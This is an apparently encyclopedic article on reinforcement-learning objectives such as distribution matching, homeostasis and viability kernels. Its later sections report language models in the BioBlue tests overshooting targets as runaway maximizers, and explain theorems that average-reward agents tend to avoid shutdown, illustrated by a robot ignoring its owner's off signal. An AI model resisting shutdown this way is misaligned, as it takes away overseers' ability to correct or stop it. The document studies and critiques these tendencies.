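| 2 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.3 | Always off |
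| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | Always on |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.033 | −0.033 | Always on |
| 5 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.05 | Always off |

After ten rounds, the policy has kept the machine on in seven and off in three, so the average is exactly 0.7 and both rewards are zero. This final reward alone does not favour 70 per cent over any other share, so Zahavy and colleagues use the average over all rounds instead of the last policy. Under their assumptions, the gap between the average's score and the best possible score shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Making the gap ten times smaller may therefore take a hundred times as many rounds.

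The usual formula for turning the average back into a policy sets the probability of action a in state s to d(s, a) divided by the total for s. In this example the formula gives the wrong policy, "always stay", because the average contains no switching. The machine then remains in whichever state it started in. As with the robot behind a locked door, this happens because the chain has two recurrent classes. With the four state-action targets above, the average includes switching and the formula gives the right probabilities.

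A second method, from *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023), adjusts one random policy in small steps instead of averaging over policies. It takes the reward from the slope of f at the policy's current occupancy measure. If the machine is on 80 per cent of the time, the reward is −0.1 for running and 0.1 for cooling, so the policy shifts towards cooling. With small enough steps, it settles at 70 per cent, at a tempo that depends on the starting policy. The paper cites a proof that such steps find the best policy for convex goals under some conditions, but it reports no experiments.

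### State marginal matching

Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, use a target distribution to train agents to explore before they have a task. The target is usually uniform, but a designer can give dangerous states a low weight. The agent minimizes the KL divergence between the states it visits and the target, which is the same as maximizing

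Σₛ d(s)·ln q(s) + H(d), where H(d) = −Σₛ d(s)·ln d(s)

The first term rewards visits to states with a high target weight. The second, the entropy, rewards spreading visits over many states. The effective reward for a state is ln q(s) − ln d(s), which is high for states the agent has visited less often than the target specifies. As in a convex MDP, this reward depends on the policy. The training method alternates between fitting a model to the states visited so far and finding a policy that earns a high reward under that model.

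Lee and colleagues point out that without the entropy term, the agent converges on the target's mode, its most heavily weighted state. For the machine, the first term is −0.357 if it is always on and −0.611 if it matches the target exactly, so an agent that maximized this term alone would never switch the machine off. The entropy is 0 if the machine is always on and 0.611 if it matches the target. Adding it gives totals of −0.357 and 0, so matching the target scores higher.

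Their distribution covers an episode of fixed length. They note that it approaches the long-run distribution as episodes get longer, but in short episodes the two can differ greatly. Suppose episodes last ten steps and the machine always starts on. A policy that, at each step, switches the machine off with probability 0.086 if it is on, and on with probability 0.014 if it is off, keeps it on for 70 per cent of an episode on average. If it ran indefinitely, the same policy would keep the machine on about 14 per cent of the time.

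The trained agent also relies on episodes. At the start of each one, it picks one of the policies from training at random and follows it to the end. If seven in ten of these policies keep the machine on and the rest keep it off, the average over many episodes is right. But in a single endless episode, the machine would be on all the time or never, so this method can't guarantee the right average for a machine that never restarts. In tests on simulated and real-world tasks, agents trained with this method explored faster than agents trained with earlier methods and adapted more quickly to new tasks.

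### Is maximizing utility the same as matching a distribution?

It can seem that every reward maximizer is trying to match some distribution, because any reward on a finite set of states converts into one:

q(s) = exp(r(s)) / Σₛ′ exp(r(s′))

*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) uses this conversion to compare reinforcement learning with active inference, an approach derived from the free energy principle. An active inference agent has a distribution over preferred observations, and part of its objective is the expected logarithm of that distribution. The conversion turns this part into ordinary expected reward.

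But maximizing that part is not the same as matching the distribution. If running earns 1 per step and cooling earns 0, the formula gives q(on) = 0.73. A reward maximizer keeps the machine on all the time, while an agent that matches q keeps it on 73 per cent of the time. They differ because the reward maximizer leaves out the entropy term in state marginal matching. Maximizing reward plus the entropy of the visited states is equivalent to matching q.

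The scale of the reward also affects the formula's result, though it doesn't change what a maximizer does. If running earns 10 instead of 1, q(on) rises to 99.995 per cent. As the scale grows, the distribution concentrates on the best states, so utility maximization is a limiting case of matching a distribution. A target such as 70/30, which gives weight to states of different value, is outside that limit.

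An active inference agent's full objective also includes a term for the information it expects to gain. When observations reveal the state exactly, this term equals the entropy of the predicted next state, so the full objective is again to minimize a divergence from the preferred distribution. But the divergence is measured from the prediction for each step, not from the share of time spent in each state. The machine always obeys its controller, so either action makes the next state certain and its entropy zero. The agent would therefore choose "on" at every step instead of keeping the machine on 70 per cent of the time.

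### A policy that acts on the distribution

Shen, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) asked in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* when a policy brings a distribution to its target and keeps it there. A stable expected cost does not guarantee this. If every step moves an object to the mirror-image position on the other side of a target point, its distance from the target never changes, so its expected cost is constant. But a cloud of objects that starts on one side of the target will switch sides at every step, forever.

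In this model, the policy takes the current probability distribution as its input and chooses one action that applies whatever the actual state is, like an operator who looks at statistics for a large fleet of identical machines and sends them all the same command. A dissimilarity, such as the KL divergence, measures how far the current distribution is from the target distribution. The target is stable if a distribution that starts close to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if the dissimilarity also tends to zero.

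Their first theorem gives conditions under which the policy with the lowest total cost makes the target asymptotically stable:

- The costs of all steps count equally, with no discounting.
- The lowest total cost is finite for the starting distribution, some policy achieves it, and it remains finite as the distribution changes.
- Under that policy, the target distribution stays as it is.
- The cost of each step is at least some increasing function of the dissimilarity, and the total cost is at most another such function. Both functions are zero at the target.

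The proof uses the remaining total cost, which can only decrease because each step removes that step's cost. If the dissimilarity stayed large, the costs would add up to more than the finite total, so the dissimilarity must tend to zero.

The theorem is about continuous states, but the on/off machine illustrates what its conditions require. If the operator can only tell a whole fleet to stay or to switch, a fleet that is entirely on can never become 70 per cent on, so its total cost is infinite and the argument doesn't apply. If the operator can instead tell each machine to switch off with probability 0.3 and on with probability 0.7, any large fleet reaches the target in one step.

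Once the fleet is at the target, however, "everyone stay" also keeps it there. Then 70 per cent of the machines would run forever and the others would never run. As with the locked door, no single machine would run for 70 per cent of the time, even though 70 per cent of the fleet would always be running.

In their main experiment, Shen and colleagues had to work with one robot at a time. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a speed limit of about 3.2. The target was a uniform distribution of speeds between 70 and 95 per cent of the limit, with the body tilted by at most 0.2 radians. The policy received its latest sensor readings and the mean and spread of speed and tilt over the last ten steps. It earned the usual reward for running fast, a bonus when the last ten steps were close to the target, and a penalty that grew the more they differed from it. Such a short window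 also constrains how quickly the robot changes speed, since each stretch of ten steps has to contain roughly the right mix.

They combined this method with PPO and with SAC, another standard learning algorithm, and trained each version five times. The table compares versions that also had a limit on speeding. Distance is the average amount by which speeds would have to shift to match the target. "Near target" is the share of steps in the second half of an episode at which the last ten steps were close enough to the target to earn the bonus.

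| Version | Distance, no noise | Distance, sensor noise | Near target, no noise | Near target, sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.73 | 0.81 | 23% | 21% |
| SAC with recent statistics | 0.30 | 0.21 | 22% | 68% |
| SAC with statistics and target | 0.13 | 0.14 | 99% | 87% |
| PPO | 0.21 | 0.52 | 78% | 45% |
| PPO with recent statistics | 0.32 | 0.79 | 55% | 42% |
| PPO with statistics and target | 0.13 | 0.66 | 97% | 46% |

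With SAC, the full method was clearly best. Without noise, it broke the speed limit about once per thousand-step episode, compared with 219 times for SAC without a speeding limit. With PPO, the full method lost its lead under moderate sensor noise. It ended up further from the target than PPO with only the speeding limit, and it broke the speed limit more often (16 times per episode, compared with 10).

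The comparison favours the full method in one respect, because only its reward included the target. The two versions with recent statistics but no target are a fairer test of whether it helps to show the policy its own distribution. With SAC, adding the statistics and changing nothing else cut the distance from 1.04 to 0.30. With PPO, the statistics brought the robot no closer to the target. Without the speeding limit, only two of the five SAC runs with statistics and target stayed in the target band.

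Shen and colleagues checked their stability conditions in a one-dimensional example where they knew the true dynamics, but not for the HalfCheetah policies. The guarantees in the example were very cautious. With 800 training transitions, one guarantee ensured progress only until the distribution was within 0.52 of the target, measured by mean and standard deviation, but the learned policy settled within 0.001.

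### Can a reward express every goal?

The trouble with the 70/30 target is relevant to a broader dispute about the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. According to this hypothesis, all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing expected total reward. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal and what the reward may depend on.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step and not on earlier history, cannot express every goal. This holds for each of three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. The result is for a finite MDP with deterministic policies and a discounted value from a fixed starting state.

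One of their examples, with two states and two actions, works like the following case. A guard robot goes back and forth between two doors and can lock each one or leave it unlocked. The owner accepts any policy that leaves at most one door unlocked, which covers three of the four possible policies. If a reward makes all three equally good, leaving either door unlocked must not lower the total reward. Leaving both unlocked then doesn't lower it either, so the one unacceptable policy is equally good too. The problem is avoided if the acceptable policies may differ in value, as long as they are all better than the unacceptable one. The owner can then give more reward for locking a door than for leaving it unlocked. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task or establish that there is none.

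A reward can, however, express any single deterministic policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that the designer can give a reward of +1 when the agent takes the policy's action and −1 otherwise. But a designer who can write this reward already knows what the agent should do. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues make a similar objection to defining goals as behaviour, because the agent would then use its intelligence for little except carrying out the policy.

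Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, without reference to any environment. They prove that a Markov reward expresses such a preference exactly when it satisfies five axioms. Four are the classic von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for rational choice under risk:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the owner prefers one or is indifferent.
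- **Transitivity:** preferences don't go round in circles.
- **Independence:** if A is at least as good as B, then a chance of A is at least as good as the same chance of B, with everything else equal.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step. If γ is always 1, this covers total and average reward, and a constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* likewise concludes that the four classic axioms are not enough for an ordinary additive reward.

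The 70/30 target violates one of these axioms, and which one depends on how the owner interprets it. If the owner judges the distribution over many runs by its KL divergence from the target, independence fails. A machine that is always on is better than one that is always off, because its divergence is 0.36 rather than 1.20. By independence, replacing some of the always-on runs with always-off runs can't be an improvement. But replacing 30 per cent of them produces exactly the target.

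If the owner instead scores each run by the squared difference between its own share and 70 per cent, the four classic axioms hold and the fifth fails. In a nine-step log, six steps on (67 per cent) is closer to the target than seven (78 per cent). Adding an "off" step to the beginning of both logs brings the one with seven steps on to exactly 70 per cent and the other to 60. This reverses their order, so γ would have to be negative.

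A utility function over whole histories still exists in the second case, and it yields a reward equal to the change in utility at each step. This reward isn't Markov because it depends on the history so far. Bowling and colleagues point out that such a reward can require remembering the whole history, but for a goal about the share of time spent in a state, a tally of visits and a step counter are enough.

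Researchers also disagree about whether all reasonable goals should satisfy the classic axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that the reward hypothesis excludes goals whose parts are incomparable or have no common measure. For example, an owner might care about both output and safety without being able to say how much output a given loss of safety is worth, but the completeness axiom requires the owner to have an answer. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the agent will have to choose between the two anyway, but this doesn't show that its choice reflects a preference the owner had.

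The main positions differ more in their assumptions than in their mathematics:

| Work | What a goal is | What the reward may use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abel and colleagues | A set or ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, in a given environment | The current step | Some goals have no suitable reward |
| Bowling and colleagues | A preference over distributions of histories | The current step, with a discount that may vary | A suitable reward exists exactly when five axioms hold |
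| Zahavy and colleagues | A convex function of the occupancy measure | The current step and the agent's past policies | A changing reward works where a fixed one may fail |

Whether a fixed reward can express a goal also depends on how the designer describes the state. Suppose the on/off machine has a clock that repeatedly counts from 1 to 10. The owner can give a reward of 1 when the machine is on at counts 1 to 7 or off at counts 8 to 10, and 0 otherwise. This is a fixed Markov reward on the enlarged state, and every policy with the highest gain keeps the machine on for exactly 70 per cent of the time in the long run. But this reward also fixes the schedule. A machine that ran for 70 steps and then cooled for 30 would meet the original target but average a reward of only 0.58 per step.

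## Keeping a variable within limits

A person whose body temperature was 30°C half the time and 44°C the other half would average 37°C but would not survive, because being too cold does not make up for having been too hot. A target for body temperature therefore has to limit how far the temperature strays from 37°C, how often it does so, or both.

Suppose the owner of an animal wants its temperature to stay between 36 and 38°C. The owner can constrain the long-run mean, the share of time outside the range, or the temperature at every moment. The table shows which of these constraints each of four temperature patterns meets.

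| Pattern | Mean | Time outside the range | In range at every moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 37°C | 37°C | 0% | Yes |
| Half at 30°C, half at 44°C | 37°C | 100% | No |
| 37°C, but 46°C for one hour in every thousand | 37.009°C | 0.1% | No |
| Always 35.5°C | 35.5°C | 100% | No |

The third pattern has a nearly perfect mean and would meet a 1 per cent limit on time outside the range, but the first hour at 46°C would kill the animal. The fourth fails all three tests but is probably much less dangerous.

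Keeping a variable in range at every moment also satisfies the two weaker constraints, on its mean and on the time it spends outside the range, but neither of those implies the other. The second pattern has the right mean but is never in range. A furnace that overshoots by 1,000 degrees for 1 per cent of the time is in range for the rest, but its mean is 10 degrees too high.

Limiting the mean *squared* deviation from a setpoint is a compromise, because it makes large deviations rare without ruling them out. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share of time spent at least k degrees from the setpoint is at most the mean squared deviation divided by k². If the mean squared deviation of an animal's body temperature from 37°C is 0.04, the animal is at least one degree off for at most 4 per cent of the time. But the same limit would allow it to be eight degrees off for 0.06 per cent of the time, or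 about five hours a year.

The right constraint depends on the harm a lapse does. Constraining the mean is enough if surpluses cancel shortfalls, as in an annual energy budget. Limiting the share of time spent outside the range is enough if each hour outside does about the same, limited harm. If a lapse is irreversible, the variable must stay within the range at every moment. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) gives the example of a body temperature above 45°C, from which an organism can never return.

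### The viability kernel

A variable can be in the middle of its range when it is already too late to keep it within those limits. Suppose an incubator has to stay between 35 and 39°C. Its temperature changes by whole degrees, and its trend is the number of degrees it gained in the last minute. Each minute, a controller can raise or lower the trend by at most 1. If the incubator is at 37°C with a trend of +3, even with maximum cooling it gains two degrees in the next minute and one in the minute after that, reaching 40°C.

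The viability kernel of a range is the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the system in the range forever. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) takes the concept from Aubin's 1991 work on viability theory and applies it to a lake next to a farm. From states outside the kernel, even the most severe controls can't stop the lake from becoming eutrophic (overloaded with nutrients) or the farming from becoming unsustainable.

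In temporal logic notation, the kernel of C contains the states from which an agent can achieve G C. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) also defines the capture basin of a target set, which contains the states from which the system can reach that set. If the target is C, these are the states from which an agent can achieve F C. The incubator at 37°C with a trend of +3 is outside the kernel but inside the kernel's capture basin, because it can peak at 40°C and then come back. This matters to an owner who can tolerate a brief overshoot.

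*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) computes a kernel by starting with the states and actions that don't lead to immediate failure, removing those that lead to a state with no safe action left, and repeating this until nothing changes. With trends from −3 to +3, the incubator has 35 states in its range. Six of them lead out of the range in the next minute whatever the controller does, including 39°C with a trend of +2. The next pass removes 37°C with a trend of +3, because its best action leads to 39°C with a trend of +2. It also removes the mirror image, 37°C with a trend of −3. Another pass removes nothing, so the kernel has 27 states.

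A larger system may have too many states for this. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) describes how to approximate the kernel from both sides. The states from which the system can last k steps include the whole kernel, so they give an upper estimate. For a lower estimate, the designer can use any set of acceptable states where, from each state, some action keeps the system in the set. The designer can then keep the system in that set without finding the whole kernel. For the incubator, one such set is every temperature in range with a trend between −1 and +1, which covers 15 of the 27 states.

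Keeping a system in the kernel often leaves an agent a lot of freedom. Every control is acceptable in the interior of the lake's kernel, and the choice narrows only at the boundary. An agent can therefore pursue another goal, such as high output, until the system gets close to the boundary. A proactive maintenance goal works this way, while a reactive one may not prompt any action until the system has left the kernel.

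The kernel can also be empty, meaning that the system cannot stay in the range forever from any starting state. *The method of characteristics revisited* considers systems that follow a continuous law in a closed and bounded range. If the kernel of such a system is empty, there is a fixed time by which every trajectory has left the range. The owner then has to widen the range or give the controller more power.

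Random disturbances make it harder to keep a variable within limits at every moment. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) defines the robust kernel as the set of starting states from which a single strategy can keep the system in range under every disturbance scenario the model allows. If draughts can also change the incubator's trend by 1 in either direction each minute, and the controller can't foresee them, the robust kernel is empty because the draughts can cancel every correction.

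Real draughts rarely do this for long, so the owner might accept a small risk instead. But if the system has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving its range each day, its chance of staying in range is 69 per cent over a year and under 3 per cent over ten years. Over an unlimited time it falls to zero. So when some risk always remains, a requirement to stay in range at every moment needs a time limit.

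### Rewards for reducing a drive

A designer can use the kernel to identify safe states, but an agent that doesn't know its own dynamics has to learn how to stay in them. Keramati and Gutkin's theory of homeostatic reinforcement learning describes how animals might do this. It builds on Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory from the 1940s, which explained reward as the satisfaction of a bodily need.

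In the theory, an animal's internal state H is a list of regulated variables, such as temperature and glucose level, and each variable has a setpoint hᵢ*. The drive measures how far the state is from the setpoints:

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine its shape. If both are 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for a step is the fall in drive:

rₜ = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

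For a single variable with n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the squared deviation from the setpoint. A meal that supplies one unit of energy is worth 16 − 9 = 7 to an animal four units short, 4 − 1 = 3 to one two units short, and 0 − 1 = −1 to one at the setpoint. This fits the finding that rats work harder for food when they are hungrier.

Learning from these rewards can also lead an agent to counter a deviation before it occurs. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin cite, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals received the cue but no ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm up in advance. Unlike a thermostat that reacts only to the current temperature, a simulated agent learned the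 same response, because warming up early reduced the later deviation.

Keramati and Gutkin also simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the setpoint and knew nothing about which actions were harmful. Over 1,500 trials, none went further than 61 units from the setpoint. An agent that starts by moving at random usually turns back before it has gone far, and then learns that moving away is punishing. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals could learn this way to avoid lethal states they have never experienced. But such learning doesn't guarantee safety, since at least one agent would have died if a deviation of 50 units had been lethal.

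### Why the rewards average zero

Over T steps, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The sum telescopes, leaving only the first and last drives. If the drive has a maximum, the absolute value of the average reward per step is at most that maximum divided by T, so the average tends to zero as T grows. Every policy therefore has a gain of zero.

If drive is the plain distance from 37°C, a body that alternates between 30°C and 44°C has a drive of 7 at both temperatures. Starting from 37°C, it gets a reward of −7 on the first step and 0 on every later step. A body that stays at 37°C gets 0 on every step, so the two have the same gain, 0. A drive that grows by one unit per step forever gives a gain of −1, but every policy that keeps the drive bounded has a gain of 0, however harmful it is.

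To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus b for tasty food. If the drive is the squared deviation from the setpoint and each meal adds K units, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by b/(2K), a small shift if the bonus is small. Under the average-reward criterion, however, the drive terms average zero, so the average reward per step is b times the average number of meals per step. The best policy is then to eat as often as possible without letting the drive grow indefinitely, however small the bonus.

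An owner who wants to use a long-run average should therefore penalize the drive itself, with a reward of −D(Hₜ₊₁) at each step. The steady body then has a gain of 0 and the alternating one a gain of −7. Keeping the original rewards and breaking ties in gain by bias would give the same ranking, because the bias equals the starting drive minus the long-run average drive. Breaking ties this way works only if there is no bonus, since the gains have to be exactly equal.

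Keramati and Gutkin avoid the problem by discounting. For a discount factor γ below 1, the discounted rewards add up to

Σₜ γᵗ·rₜ = D₀ − (1 − γ)·Σₜ γᵗ·D(Hₜ₊₁)

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so maximizing discounted reward is the same as minimizing the discounted sum of drives. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum of the alternating body's drives is 70, so its discounted reward is 0 − 0.1 × 70 = −7.

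When γ is 1, the second term disappears. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk over hills between two fixed points, where descents cancel out the climbs. If early heights count for more than later ones, the best route goes downhill at once and stays at the bottom for as long as possible. They conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable, and suggest that this is why animals discount at all. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, also say that the optimality proof requires discounting.

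This requirement comes from using the fall in drive as the reward. An agent that is penalized for the drive itself can give all steps equal weight and still learn to stay near its setpoint. So the argument explains discounting in animals only if their brains calculate reward as a fall in drive.

Yoshida and colleagues also note a link to reward shaping, a technique that speeds up learning by adding rewards that don't change which policy is best. The link becomes clear if one splits the reward into two parts:

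D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁) = [D(Hₜ) − γ·D(Hₜ₊₁)] − (1 − γ)·D(Hₜ₊₁)

The part in square brackets is a shaping reward. If the drive is bounded, the discounted total of this reward is D₀ under every policy, so it can help the agent learn but can't affect which policy is best. Only the penalty on the drive affects that, and its weight is just 1 per cent when γ = 0.99.

Even a direct penalty on the drive limits only its average. Being one degree off all the time gives the same average distance as being seven degrees off for one step in seven and on target otherwise. Squaring the distance makes the second pattern seven times as bad as the first, but no exponent rules out a rare lethal deviation. To prevent one, the designer can restrict the agent to actions that keep the state in the viability kernel. A weaker option is to include "dead" as a permanent state with a high drive, so that any policy that eventually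 kills the animal has a poor long-run average.

### Language models in the BioBlue tests

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025; revised February 2026) tested whether two language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, could keep variables near their targets over many steps in four simple text-based tasks. At each step, the model read the current values, replied with one or two whole numbers and received its rewards as text. It could also see the whole history of the run.

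Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each task. The project's code repository, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, describes the outcomes in words, and the table combines these descriptions with details from the paper.

| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one variable near its target | Mostly succeeded | Mostly succeeded |
| Hold two independent variables near their targets | Failed, sometimes extremely | Failed |
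| Harvest a crop that regrows | Harvested too little | Harvested too much |
| Divide ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns | Failed | Failed, but mostly succeeded when told to balance them |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report failure rates, and some runs succeeded throughout. An accompanying post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, explains that averages over runs would hide the pattern because failures begin at different steps and the model may neglect either variable. That is a good reason to publish individual runs, as they do, but they could still count how many runs failed.

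The two-variable task produced the most striking failures. Each variable had a target of 100, and random fluctuations moved it up or down by a few units at each step. The models could add to a variable but not subtract from it, so after an overshoot they had to wait for the fluctuations to bring it back down. Both models could wait when they controlled only one variable.

In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about 40 steps and then kept adding to the second variable after it had passed its target. The variable was 24 units too high at step 48 and 227 too high at the end. In another run, the amounts the model added began to rise by five each time, from 15 to 20, 25, 30 and 35. By step 99 it was adding 325 at once, and the second variable ended 10,978 above its target. In the published excerpts from this run, the first variable stays within ten units of its target.

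Models failed in a similar way on the task with diminishing returns. In one run without the hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its ten units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it gave all ten to the first goal. It was still doing this at step 100, when the totals were 1,076 and 154. GPT-4o mini did much the same in one of its runs, even with the hint. The harvesting failures were milder. In one run, GPT-4o mini let the crop grow to its maximum and then repeatedly harvested 2, 3 and 4 units, although nothing in the task gave it a reason to follow such a cycle.

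Pihlakas and colleagues report that models usually don't recover once they start to fail. The design of the two-variable task partly explains this. The largest downward fluctuation in the published excerpts is 7 units, so even falling that much every step, a variable 10,978 too high would need more than 1,500 steps to return to its target. But the models also failed to wait when waiting was bringing a variable back toward its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini added almost nothing for four steps, and the second variable fell from 48 units above its target to 31. The model then started adding 5 per step again, and the variable ended 131 too high.

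### Explanations and limits

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest four possible causes:

- The models may continue the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the instructions.
- Training by reinforcement learning may have given them a tendency to maximize without limit when they are uncertain.
- Training may have added up different kinds of reward linearly, in which case pursuing a single goal is often good enough.
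- Long, repetitive exchanges may shift the models' internal activations towards more erratic behaviour, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose cautiously compare to stress or boredom in people.

The first explanation fits the published runs best. It accounts for the harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units, the amounts that rise by five, and the tendency of mistakes to persist. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* also favours this explanation, but leaves open why the runaway failures occurred only in tasks with more than one objective. Linear rewards could explain why a model puts everything into one of two open-ended goals. They explain overshooting a target less well, because the feedback got worse in that case. Pihlakas (2025) says in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* that the rewards became negative and the models ignored them.

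One of the tests that Pihlakas proposes would help to separate these explanations by removing the model's earlier replies from what it sees. The model doesn't need them, because the current values are enough to determine the right action. If it then stopped adding to a variable that was already far too high, that would support the first explanation, that it imitates its own replies. If it kept adding, imitation could not be the cause.

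The evidence is limited in other ways. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested two small models from 2024, with ten runs per task, and identified failures by inspecting the logs, not by a fixed criterion. All the prompts told the model to "optimise for the best rewards". This instruction might itself encourage maximizing, although it did little harm in the one-variable task. The experiments also don't show whether a reminder of the targets every few steps would have prevented the failures.

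Pihlakas's plan includes an automatic measure of how often and how early models start to fail, comparisons between models, and possible remedies such as reminders and shorter histories. It reports no results, and nobody appears to have published a replication on newer models. The closest independent evidence that Pihlakas and colleagues cite is Vending-Bench, a test in which language models run a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs, and the models rarely recovered from the worst failures. As in BioBlue, a full context window did not seem to be the cause. The failures included forgotten orders and misread delivery schedules, so they support the general finding that models can fail late in long tasks, but not the claim that they turn into maximizers.

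## What an agent with an average-reward goal tends to seek

An agent that pursues its goal perfectly can still cause trouble for its owner, because many different goals favour some of the same behaviour, such as staying switched on. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved several results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, including some about agents that maximize the gain, the long-run average reward per step.

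### Recurrent state distributions

Suppose a robot is standing outside a building when its owner signals it to shut down. If it obeys, it enters the state "off" and never leaves. It can also ignore the signal and go into a hallway, which leads to rooms A, B and C. Once in a room, it can stay there or move to either of the others, and the owner can no longer switch it off.

A recurrent state distribution (RSD) is a policy's occupancy measure from a given start, with the actions left out. Turner and colleagues define the set of RSDs available from state s as

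RSD(s) = { lim (γ → 1) (1 − γ)·f(π, s, γ) : π is a deterministic stationary policy }

where f lists the expected visits to each state, with a visit t steps ahead weighted by γᵗ. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, and as γ approaches 1, the first few steps stop mattering.

The robot has eight RSDs. It can spend all its time switched off, all of it in one room (three ways), half in each of two rooms (three ways), or a third in each room. The hallway's share is zero in all eight, so its reward doesn't affect the gain.

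Only four of the eight options can be the single best choice for a fixed reward on states, because a patrol earns only the average reward of the rooms it visits. The decision therefore depends only on whether off, A, B or C has the highest reward.

### One shutdown state against three rooms

Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Ties have probability zero, and each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward. Obeying the signal is therefore optimal with probability 1/4, and staying out of shutdown is optimal with probability 3/4, whatever the distribution.

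The long-run criterion matters here because a robot that cared only about the next step would compare the reward for being off with the reward for the hallway, and would obey half the time. A robot that maximizes the gain also considers the three rooms beyond the hallway.

With n rooms instead of three, the probability that staying out is optimal is n/(n + 1). That is 50 per cent for one room, about 91 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for 99. Extra doors between the rooms don't change the probability, because they add only patrols. A state that the agent can revisit but not stay in does increase it. Turner and colleagues give an example with one shutdown state, three states the agent can stay in, and one that it can visit at most every other step. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, this last state raises the probability from 75 to about 76 per cent.

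### What the theorems prove

The theorems cover every way of shuffling any given assignment of rewards to states, so they don't require the rewards to be drawn independently. If the robot's four final states have four different rewards, there are 24 ways to assign those rewards to the states. "Off" has the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 it is optimal to ignore the signal.

Turner and colleagues' main theorem on average reward compares two sets of RSDs. It applies if swapping pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and if neither set shares states with any other RSD that could be the single best choice. Under these conditions, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set as favour the smaller. For example, an agent that must choose permanently between a wing with two rooms and a wing with six will usually do better in the larger wing.

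It follows that average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any given state that the agent can stay in forever. This applies to both room A and "off". But the robot can pass through room A on its way to room B, while it can't leave "off" once it enters. Average-optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown completely, though they may still visit room A.

The original corollary guaranteed only that at least half of the shuffles favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that with n other states to stay in, at least n shuffles favour avoiding shutdown for every one that favours accepting it. They suggest that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one state-based reward function in a million makes immediate death average-optimal.

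Turner and colleagues connect these results with power, which they define as the ability to achieve a range of goals. When only the long run counts, a state's power is the best average reward the agent can get from there, averaged over possible reward functions. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, each room in the building has a power of 3/4, the expected maximum of three draws, and "off" has a power of 1/2. But the more powerful option isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between states with powers of 3/4 and 2/3. Moving to the more powerful state is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

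### What counting leaves out

A real agent has one reward function, which someone usually chose for a reason rather than by random shuffling. The robot's owner could give a high reward for being off after a signal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find. The robot has a reason to provoke the signal if being off after it gives more reward than working, and a reason to ignore the signal if being off gives less. If both give the same reward, the gain gives the robot no reason to do either.

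Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that counting shuffles reveals little about how any given agent will behave. Thorstad imagines a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but not necessarily one this person could easily have had. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more shuffles that favour crime, but doesn't make the person more likely to be a criminal. Turner and colleagues' model doesn't cover how an agent learns its values, so it can't show which shuffles are likely.

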